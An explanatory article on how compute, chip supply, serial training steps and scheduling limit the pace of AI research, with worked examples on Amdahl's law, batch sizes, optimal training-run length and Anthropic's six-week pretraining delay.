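# Physical Limits on the Speed of AI Research: Experiments, Chips and Electricity

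## What does an AI laboratory need besides ideas?

An AI laboratory is an organization that develops artificial intelligence systems. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model of this kind is a neural network: a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which a training program tunes a little at a time until the network's answers improve. The tuning takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Laboratories do it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations side by side, and a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

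Laboratories also look for methods that produce a more capable model with the same chips, or the same capability with less computing. This is usually called algorithmic progress. It starts with ideas, but researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether an idea works. They have to test it on computers, which takes chips and time.

Those two requirements stand out more as the thinking takes less effort. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Writing code and running experiments there now take almost no human time, but they still take computing power.

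### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if it were trained on easy passages before hard ones. Coming up with the idea takes an afternoon. In interviews that the research group Epoch AI published in 2024, AI researchers described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses came quickly and implementation was slow. To test the idea, the researcher or a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code on its own) has to write a program that sorts the passages, modify the training program, and create a test to compare the new model with one trained the old way.

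Researchers then have to wait for chips. They share GPUs through a scheduler, a program that holds each job in a queue until enough chips are free. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, logged 7,399 jobs over ten days in fall 2024 on a university cluster of 319 GPUs. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for jobs that needed several. Chemists and chemical engineers reserved about 60% of the GPU time there, so these figures are a poor guide to the wait inside an AI company, but companies have queues too. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the GPU shortage affects even the research teams of Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips.

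Part of the wait on the university cluster came from poor management. Jobs queued for days while the cluster used only 29% of its computing capacity. Capacity went unused because users reserved whole GPUs and left them mostly idle, and because the running times they requested for about 80% of jobs were far from the actual ones, so the scheduler worked from bad estimates.

A job's wall-clock time is the calendar time it takes from start to finish, however many chips it uses. Researchers usually begin with a small model, which needs little computing and exposes most of the bugs, and repeat the test on a larger one if the result looks good. Testing on larger models matters because some methods fail on small models but succeed on big ones. Most experiments lead only to another experiment. After each one, someone has to read the result, decide whether the difference is more than noise, and then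 drop the idea, change it or run a larger test.

An idea that survives testing goes into a final training run, which produces a released model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's research roughly as designing an improvement, writing the evaluations, building the infrastructure to test it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behavior, and adding successful improvements to a core training run. A problem at any one step can delay the whole cycle.

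Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. All but running consist of thinking, writing and talking, which a faster mind could shorten. A quick and tireless observer can catch a failing run sooner and restart it, but the speed of the chips still limits how fast the computation finishes.

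### Labor, chips and data

Economists treat research as a kind of production. The inputs to AI research are cognitive labor, research compute and data. Cognitive labor is the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Research compute is the computing power that a laboratory uses to develop models, mainly for experiments, rather than to serve users.

A laboratory uses its chips mainly for experiments, final training runs and answering the public's questions. A GPU busy with one of these is unavailable for the others. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs took less than half of the money spent on computing for research and development at all three companies they examined. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released to the public.

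AI systems that do research need chips for their own thinking as well as for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models these two uses separately. It cites OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The base was small, and Cunningham and colleagues guess that spending on this use remains low compared with salaries and experiments. Still, cognitive labor and chips are less separate than they were when all the researchers were human, because a laboratory can now use chips to produce cognitive labor.

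Laboratories also need data, which may run short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite projections that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, laboratories get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check, which requires more computing instead of more text. This works less well in biology or robotics, where the check is a physical trial.

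### Doing more at once and finishing sooner

With ten times the chips, a laboratory can run ten times as many experiments at once and get more results each month, but each result may not arrive any sooner. This matters when the next piece of work depends on that result. For example, a team that wants to combine the best training schedule with the best network design may have to find the schedule first, because the best design could change with it. Steps that cannot begin until an earlier one has finished are called serial, and extra chips or people cannot remove that wait. Extra chips do directly speed up work made of parallel steps, which do not depend on one another.

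Brooks's law, a 1975 rule of thumb from software engineering, holds that adding people to a late project makes it later, since everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, arguing that they speed up routine subtasks but, on a novel task, have to wait for the one person who must think it through.

### Amdahl's law

Since the 1960s, computer engineers have had a formula for how much the steps that must run in order limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, was arguing against colleagues who expected large speedups from joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went to housekeeping, such as moving and arranging data, which apparently had to happen in order. Programmers might cut that housekeeping by a factor of two,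 but probably not by three. The remainder would limit the overall speedup to five to seven times, however many processors shared the other work.

Amdahl's paper contained no equation. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the form that engineers now use:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + *p*/*N*)

Here *s* is the serial share of the original running time, *p* is the remaining share (so *s* + *p* = 1), and *N* is the number of processors working on that remainder. As *N* grows, *p*/*N* shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches, but never exceeds, 1/*s*.

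When only one part of a job gets faster, the other part limits the overall speed-up. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with four days of thinking and coding and six of computation. If the researchers thought and coded thirty times faster, their four days would shrink to 4/30, or about 0.13 of a day, but the computation would still take six days. The cycle would then take about 6.1 days, a speed-up of about 1.6. Even infinitely fast researchers would have to wait six days for the computation, so the speed-up can't exceed 10/6, or about 1.67.

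Most of the gain from faster thinking comes early. Thinking twice as fast saves two days, and going from twice to thirty times as fast saves less than two more. By then computation takes up 98% of the cycle, so doubling the speed of the chips would nearly double the pace of the work, while another thirtyfold gain in thinking speed would barely change it.

The ten-day split is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it:

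| Share of the cycle spent thinking and coding | Speed-up from thirtyfold faster thinking | Limit at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 5 |
| 95% | 12 | 20 |
| 99% | 23 | 100 |

Real experiments fall all along this range. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that small experiments are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code, so these belong near the bottom of the table. Near-frontier experiments, which are large enough for their results to carry over to the biggest current models, belong nearer the top.

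Anthropic has already seen this effect internally. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic reports that human review of the code then became a new bottleneck. AI reviewers may take over that work because it is cognitive labor, but a six-day computation can't be shortened that way.

### Why the law is only a first approximation

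Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed amount of work, and Gustafson objected to that assumption. At Sandia National Laboratories, a team ran three physics simulations on 1,024 processors, with serial shares between 0.4% and 0.8%. For shares that small, the formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but the team measured 1,016 to 1,021. The explanation was that scientists used the bigger machine to run bigger problems. They chose a finer grid or more time steps, which increased the parallel work, while the serial part took about as long as before and so became a smaller share of the total.

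Researchers who thought thirty times faster would also change which experiments they ran. They could spend the equivalent of weeks deciding what to run, design one test to settle two questions, find the smallest model on which the answer would hold, and stop a hopeless run in its first hour. Forethought's interviewees described a broader kind of bug, in which an experiment runs perfectly but is designed to answer a misguided question. If better choices halved the computation needed for each useful result, the ten-day cycle would fall to 3.1 days and the speed-up would rise from 1.6 to 3.2. The interviewees disagreed about how much researchers could improve their choices. One thought that competent researchers already choose nearly as well as noisy results allow.

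Gustafson's argument only partly applies here, though. The extra work at Sandia ran on extra processors, while the fast thinkers have only the chips they had before, so they must get more out of each hour of computing. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. The two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) give opposite answers about how easily thinking can replace research compute.

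The formula can also overestimate the gain from faster coding, because it covers only one idea going through one cycle and assumes that chips are available when the code is ready. In a laboratory whose GPUs are already busy day and night, faster coding lengthens the queue without increasing the number of jobs completed per month. One of Forethought's interviewees described this situation, with a backlog of experiments already waiting to run.

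### Hours, months and years

The delays in AI research differ in length by a factor of thousands. Queues for installed chips last hours or days, perhaps weeks for large requests at busy times. Large training runs can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note. Getting additional chips takes longer still. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time, meaning the time between ordering something and having it in use, for each scale of purchase:

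| What a laboratory or its suppliers must do | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Rent up to a few thousand GPUs | Close to none |
| Buy tens of thousands of GPUs | About half a year |
| Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| Greatly expand an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

These are typical figures, and some builders have been faster. xAI finished its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. A data center also needs electricity. To draw it from the grid, the developer must join an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a grid operator or utility to study and approve their connection. This wait can add years to a project.

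Jobs wait in a laboratory's queue because the supply of GPUs takes much longer to expand. A job may wait two days because the stock is limited, and nobody can add more GPUs by next month than suppliers have already built. New software has no such lag, since a laboratory can use a better model for research almost as soon as training ends. This is why Chan and colleagues expect any sudden acceleration to begin with software.

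In March 2024, Forethought asked five researchers how much faster AI would advance if thirty AI copies replaced each employee of an AI company. Each copy would be as skilled as the employee it replaced and think thirty times as fast. The copies would run on their own chips, while the computing available for experiments and training would grow only as fast as it would have without them. Thirty copies could prepare thirty experiments at once, and their speed would greatly reduce the thinking time between steps that must be done in order. But a training run on the same chips would take just as long.

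## Why does a large training run take months, and could it take less?

A training run is a series of small corrections, each starting from the result of the one before. It begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The training program feeds the model a batch of text and measures how far off its predictions were. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, to shrink the error. The program changes the parameters slightly and feeds in the next batch. It can't calculate the thousandth update before making the 999th, because the thousandth depends on the parameters the 999th produces.

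Two lines of arithmetic give the length of the run:

number of updates = training tokens / tokens per batch

wall-clock time = number of updates × seconds per update

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the training data for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI has not published the batch size, but 4 million tokens is a reasonable figure for a large model. At that size, the run would need 2.5 million updates. If the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, each update would take about 3.1 seconds.

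To finish in 45 days, the laboratory would have to make each update in half the time or make half as many updates. Doubling the number of chips can achieve either, up to a point. The laboratory could spread the same batch over more chips to make each update faster, or process a batch twice as large in the same three seconds to reduce the number of updates needed.

### Why larger batches stop helping

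A batch is a sample of the text, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the best direction. A larger batch gives a better estimate. While batches are small, doubling the batch size lets the program take steps about twice as big, so training needs about half as many updates. Once the estimate is accurate, more text barely improves it. The critical batch size is the size at which the benefit of larger batches falls off.

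Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula for this that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

improvement per update = maximum improvement / (1 + *n*/*b*)

Here *b* is the batch size and *n*, the noise scale, measures how noisy the gradient is. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half the maximum improvement, and a batch ten times larger achieves 91%. If the noise scale stayed constant through a run, the formula would imply this trade between time and computing:

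| Batch size, as a multiple of the noise scale | Updates, as a multiple of the minimum | Tokens processed, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Moving from the middle row to the last cuts the number of updates by 45%, but the model has to process 5.5 times as much text. A laboratory in a hurry could train faster this way, but it would be very expensive.

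In practice the noise scale rises during training. As a model improves, its remaining errors become subtler, and it takes more examples to detect them, so later updates can use larger batches. Bigger runs can use larger batches too. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that the critical batch size grows with the computing in a run, mostly because bigger runs use more text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) relies on a rule that Zhang and colleagues fitted to measurements:

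critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the rule gives about 1.2 million tokens per batch. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens on runs of exactly that length. The best loss, a measure of prediction error, varied by no more than 0.001 for batches up to 1 million tokens, and by 0.004 at 2 million. Quality declines gradually around the threshold, so a run could use about 5,000 updates instead of about 40,000 and produce a model that is almost as good.

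For GPT-4's 10 trillion tokens, the same rule gives a critical batch of about 30 million tokens, so the run would need about 340,000 updates instead of 2.5 million. This is a large extrapolation, since the 2025 paper applied the rule to runs of at most 152 billion tokens. Even if the rule holds, the critical batch grows more slowly than the amount of text, so a run with a thousand times as much text would need about 40 times as many updates.

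### Why moving data puts a floor under each update

The other way to finish sooner is to spread each update over more chips. The chips then have to exchange results, and the time this takes does not fall as fast as the time spent on arithmetic.

Suppose each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Before each update, the GPUs have to add up their gradients and send the total to every copy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each GPU must receive about two numbers per parameter for every update, however many GPUs take part. Doubling the number of GPUs halves the arithmetic each one does but leaves its incoming traffic the same. With enough GPUs, the chips spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

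Engineers can also split a single layer of the network across GPUs, give different layers to different GPUs, or divide a model into specialized parts that each handle only some of the tokens. The largest runs combine all of these methods because each becomes less efficient the further engineers push it. A similar problem arises inside each chip. An Nvidia H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so if engineers cut the work into very small pieces, the arithmetic units sit idle.

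Shortage of bandwidth, the amount of data that a link carries per second, wastes chips without stopping progress altogether. A laboratory that adds GPUs still finishes sooner, just by less than it paid for. Latency, the delay before even a tiny message or calculation completes, is a harder limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication (the basic operation of a neural network) on an Nvidia A100, however small the matrices. Allowing for the network as well, they assumed 9 microseconds. An update has to pass through the layers in order, forward to make the predictions and then backward to calculate the gradient. With 100 blocks of layers, two multiplications per block and two directions, that makes 400 steps in a row:

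400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

An update cannot take less than 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips are used. That is nearly 900 times less than the 3.1 seconds in the GPT-4 example. At 3.6 milliseconds each, all 2.5 million updates would take two and a half hours. A laboratory that uses tens of thousands of GPUs would need at least tens of millions to reach that speed, and more in practice because of the waiting. The serial chain therefore accounts for very little of the time in a run of that size, which takes months because chips are scarce and expensive.

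The chain matters more for bigger runs. A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a three-month run could get with the chips and networks of 2024. They found that data movement would start to waste a large share of the computing above about 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the largest run at the time. Above about 10^31 FLOP, latency would make a three-month run impossible. A model trained at that limit would have some 400 trillion parameters and need about two billion updates, each taking the minimum 3.6 milliseconds.

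In their formulas, the largest feasible run grows with the square of the time allowed. Given enough chips, a run of 10^27 FLOP could therefore take as little as about a month without serious waste, and a run of 10^26 FLOP about nine days. The authors say their estimates of the largest feasible run could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would change these times by a factor of three to ten.

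Some of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions now look dated. They expected runs to keep growing 4.2-fold a year, which would have brought the first limit within reach around 2027. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the very largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assumed that the critical batch size rises with roughly the 0.17 power of a run's compute. The rule from Zhang and colleagues implies a power of about 0.24 if text and model grow together, so larger runs can split their work somewhat further than the 2024 estimate allowed. Neither change removes the ceiling, and a bigger change has come from the training that follows pretraining.

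### Learning from long tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. Laboratories use it after pretraining to teach models to reason, write software and work as agents. Each update requires finished attempts, and the model must write each attempt serially, one token at a time, because every token depends on the ones before it.

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at problems have become much longer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. Its guess for OpenAI's o3 is about a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 12,000 tokens takes two minutes and an attempt of a million takes almost three hours. A thousand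 updates in a row, each waiting for one attempt, would take 33 hours in the first case and 116 days in the second. The writing speed and the number of updates are illustrative, but the ratio between the two times doesn't depend on them. More chips would let the model make more attempts at once without shortening any of them. Engineers can avoid part of the wait by training the model on attempts that a slightly older version began.

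A model also learns less per unit of computing from long tasks. The essay estimates that a model in pretraining can learn about three bits of information from each token. From a task that it either passes or fails, it can learn at most one bit per attempt, or one bit per million tokens for the longest tasks. Running attempts in parallel across chips can make up for some of this. The essay acknowledges that the comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because knowing whether a program worked may be worth far more than knowing the exact wording of a website comment. Graders can also give partial credit, which provides more information than a pass or fail.

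Time pressure of this kind has already influenced what laboratories build. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5 because reinforcement learning was a better use of its effort, and applying it to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long. Larger models work through practice tasks more slowly, and each change to the method needs testing. With competitors gaining customers, OpenAI did as much as it could on a smaller model and released it in August 2025.

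AI progress has not visibly slowed, though it should have if longer tasks slow training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, points out that the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, has been growing at an increasing rate.

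Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning started small. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models used about a hundred times as much computing in pretraining as in everything afterward. Laboratories could therefore multiply the smaller amount without needing many more chips. Epoch AI cites one estimate that it was growing tenfold every four months. In September 2025 the group judged that this growth could not last much more than another year, because reinforcement learning would by then take up a large part of the computing budget.

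That year has passed, so the small starting point can't be the only reason. Goedecke suggests that laboratories have learned to waste less. By one account he repeats, an early GPT-4 run added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise to hold the total. Finding a bug like that can help more than a large shipment of chips. He also thinks a slowdown could be hard to see, because people easily notice when a model is less intelligent than they are but struggle to compare two models that both match them. A model may also complete longer tasks because it has become more persistent or better at using its tools, which may take less training than a gain in general intelligence.

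Pretraining has also improved, and it does not get slower as tasks get longer. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a graph from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that shows the company's pretraining loss falling much faster over the past year or so. This is probably the best evidence that the extra serial time has been real but small compared with the gains elsewhere.

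### Why laboratories don't train for years

A laboratory that is short of chips could train for longer on the ones it has. A two-year run does eight times as much arithmetic as a three-month run on the same machines. But hardware and methods keep improving, and a competitor who starts later can use the better ones.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple calculation. A laboratory has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a deadline *T*. It chooses a starting time *S*, buys its chips then, and trains until the deadline. The computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate *g* per year, so the total over the run is

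*F* = *H* × e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

where *H* is the computing per dollar per year at time zero. Waiting increases the exponential term and shortens the run. To find the best starting time, set the derivative of *F* with respect to *S* to zero:

*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1 = 0, so *T* − *S* = 1/*g*

The best length for a training run is 1/*g* years. At that length, waiting one more day to start makes all the remaining days better by a fraction *g*/365, which just offsets the loss of one day from the run.

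If the laboratory settles its method at the start, better algorithms have the same effect here as better chips, so the two growth rates add. Epoch AI has since updated the inputs, and estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. As continuous rates these are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 1.35 ≈ 0.30, which gives *g* ≈ 1.40 and a best length of 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI puts the range at 6.1 to 14.2 months.

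The optimum is a broad one. With these growth rates, the formula gives the following results for runs that all end on the same day:

| Length of run | Effective computing, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A laboratory loses little computing by choosing any run length between six months and a year. Even a three-month run does only a third less computing than the maximum possible, and the laboratory can use its chips for other work until the run begins.

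The answer also depends on what else improves while a laboratory waits. Using the growth rates of 2022, Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years with better hardware alone, 1.2 years with better algorithms as well, and 6.5 months when they added rising budgets, since a laboratory that waits has more money to spend. But a laboratory that can add new chips during a run has no reason to wait for a bigger budget. For that case, a correction of May 2026 gives 10.2 months with the original growth rates. Epoch AI leaves rising budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate because it thinks laboratories can now add chips partway through a run.

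Faster research would shorten the optimal training run. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, 1/*g* would fall to about 4.6 months. A laboratory whose researchers suddenly thought much faster would therefore have good reason to do shorter training runs more often, even with the same chips.

Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 of the largest language models since 2020. If that continues, runs will reach the best length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018, so once runs stop lengthening, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth. If Epoch AI's trend has held, the largest runs should now last around seven months. Developers seldom publish durations, and Chan and colleagues' figure of "three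 months or more" for large runs in 2026 is consistent with this estimate but doesn't confirm it.

Critics have compared the rule with records of past runs and found that developers do not seem to follow it. The average run used a GPU model that was about two and a half years old, and the runs showed no consistent trade-off between length and chip quality. This is not surprising, because new chips come out every year or two, so waiting a month usually brings no better hardware. A company also keeps its GPUs after a run ends, while the formula counts their whole cost against one model.

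Sevilla and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism. They argued that developers need not plan by the rule for it to hold, because those whose runs are far too long or too short will fall behind those who happen to get the length right. The group has since accepted that developers mostly weigh the improvement from more training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late. It still expects about a year to be the practical maximum, and the records support this, since the longest run the critics found lasted six months. The rule is a weak account of how companies decide, but it holds up better as an upper limit because that only requires very long runs to produce outdated models.

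### What a six-week delay costs

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the parameters needed to copy it). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial".

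A day later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a very different figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every seventeen days of delay. Lifland added that this is probably a slight underestimate.

Amodei compares six weeks with the lead one American company has over another, which he says is rarely more than a few months. Lifland instead estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and that date depends more on what researchers do in the meantime than on when one computation starts.

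His estimate assumes that research and development continue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) likewise says the delay covers only this model's pretraining. Researchers can go on testing ideas at smaller scale, and the January run can use whatever they find. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of progress make each day of training about 13% more productive. A run that would have taken 90 days could then reach the same point in 79, recovering 11 of the 42 lost days. A run of eight or nine months would recover about a month. This follows from the 1/*g* rule, because when a run is near the best length, starting it a little later delays its finish by almost nothing.

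Anthropic can also keep improving the models it already has. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for further training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then help build its successors. They admit that nobody knows how far such training can go without a better pretrained model. If it cannot go far, the six weeks would change the arrival date by much more than two to three days.

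The same group's model gives much larger effects for a delay that sounds shorter. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and finds a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait.

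A waiting period applies to every new model, and each time researchers have to work with a weaker assistant. This slows their progress, which delays the next model too. The six-week postponement happens only once and doesn't take away any existing tool. The difference depends on the assumption that AI systems do a large and growing share of the research. If people still did nearly all of it, withholding the newest model would matter less.

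*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, besides delaying the run, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to other projects, including alignment. Unlike the delay itself, this takes people away from the research that would otherwise have made up the lost time.

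## How do experiments compete for a laboratory's chips?

When a company postpones a large training run, its researchers can go on using the chips for experiments. Experiments and other preparatory work already take most of the money that laboratories spend on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated how much of that money three companies spent on final training runs:

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
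|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for basic research, experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Much of this work tests whether a method that helps a small model still helps a large one. These tests need a lot of computing, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives this as the main reason experiments cost so much.

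### Where the percentages come from

For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from figures that the company showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later reported. The figures for 2024 included $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and spent $5 billion in all. If the accounts spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would make up 8% of it.

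Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, which it thinks occupied 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 GPUs × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

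This is most of the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI estimates for all the final runs together. Even at the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, about a quarter of the $5 billion.

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents give the total they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu worked out the cost of each final run from its size:

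cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time generating text. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5% to 20% but their appendix gives 1% to 10%, which would make the same training cost more. Companies pay for computing months before a release, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

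MiniMax's share is the least certain because much of it depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. At the top of that range, final runs would account for nearly half of MiniMax's research compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware the company owns, so its true share may be below 12.3%.

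All three percentages measure spending. A dollar spent on experiments buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent on a final run, because engineers tune a final run to keep every chip busy, while experiments lose time to crashes, debugging and gaps between jobs. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would have done about 17% of the arithmetic for 9.6% of the money. Spending is still the better measure of competition for chips, because a GPU that sits idle while its user debugs is as unavailable to others as a busy one.

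### Customers want the same chips

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both still spent more on computing for research than for serving customers. According to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI's audited accounts show $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft for research and development and $6 billion under cost of revenue, the accounting line for serving customers. Zitron thinks the larger sum is most likely the cost of training models. For Anthropic, Epoch AI infers from press reports that research compute cost $4.1 billion and serving users cost $2.7 billion. Research therefore made up about 60% of the two costs combined at each company.

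Anthropic's securities filings of autumn 2026 show that it spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. That sum covers more than serving customers, so it doesn't show whether research kept its share. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, add that the filing does not disclose how much of the capacity under contract Anthropic has received or is using.

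Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how many customers it will have. Its revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and another 47% in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing at well above its long-term contract prices. A laboratory that runs short of computing can pay the higher prices, take chips from its researchers or limit how much customers can use.

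Investors may push a laboratory to use more of its chips to serve customers. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company wants to keep raising its revenue per dollar of compute. Moving chips from research to customers would raise that ratio, at least until the company's models fell behind. When a cloud company hosts a laboratory's models, however, the laboratory may be unable to reassign those chips to research. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), such hosting made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

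### How schedulers share out a cluster

Researchers share whatever remains through a scheduler, which usually combines several rules. Quotas guarantee each team a certain number of GPUs. Priorities let urgent jobs go ahead of others, and some schedulers can pause a less urgent job and later resume it from its saved progress. For a final training run, managers can reserve a block of GPUs for months, and every other job has to run on the rest.

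Large jobs are hard to schedule because all their GPUs have to start together. Suppose a job needs 800 GPUs on a cluster of 1,000, and 500 are free. If the scheduler gives the free GPUs to small jobs as they arrive, the large job may never start. If it holds them until 300 more are free, they sit idle. Many schedulers run short jobs on the held GPUs if those jobs will finish before the large job can start. This technique, called backfilling, only works if researchers can predict how long their jobs will take.

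The location of the GPUs matters too, because chips in the same server exchange data faster than chips in different servers. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) describes a Microsoft cluster whose scheduler let jobs start sooner by using GPUs scattered across servers, but the scattering affected how well the jobs used the chips.

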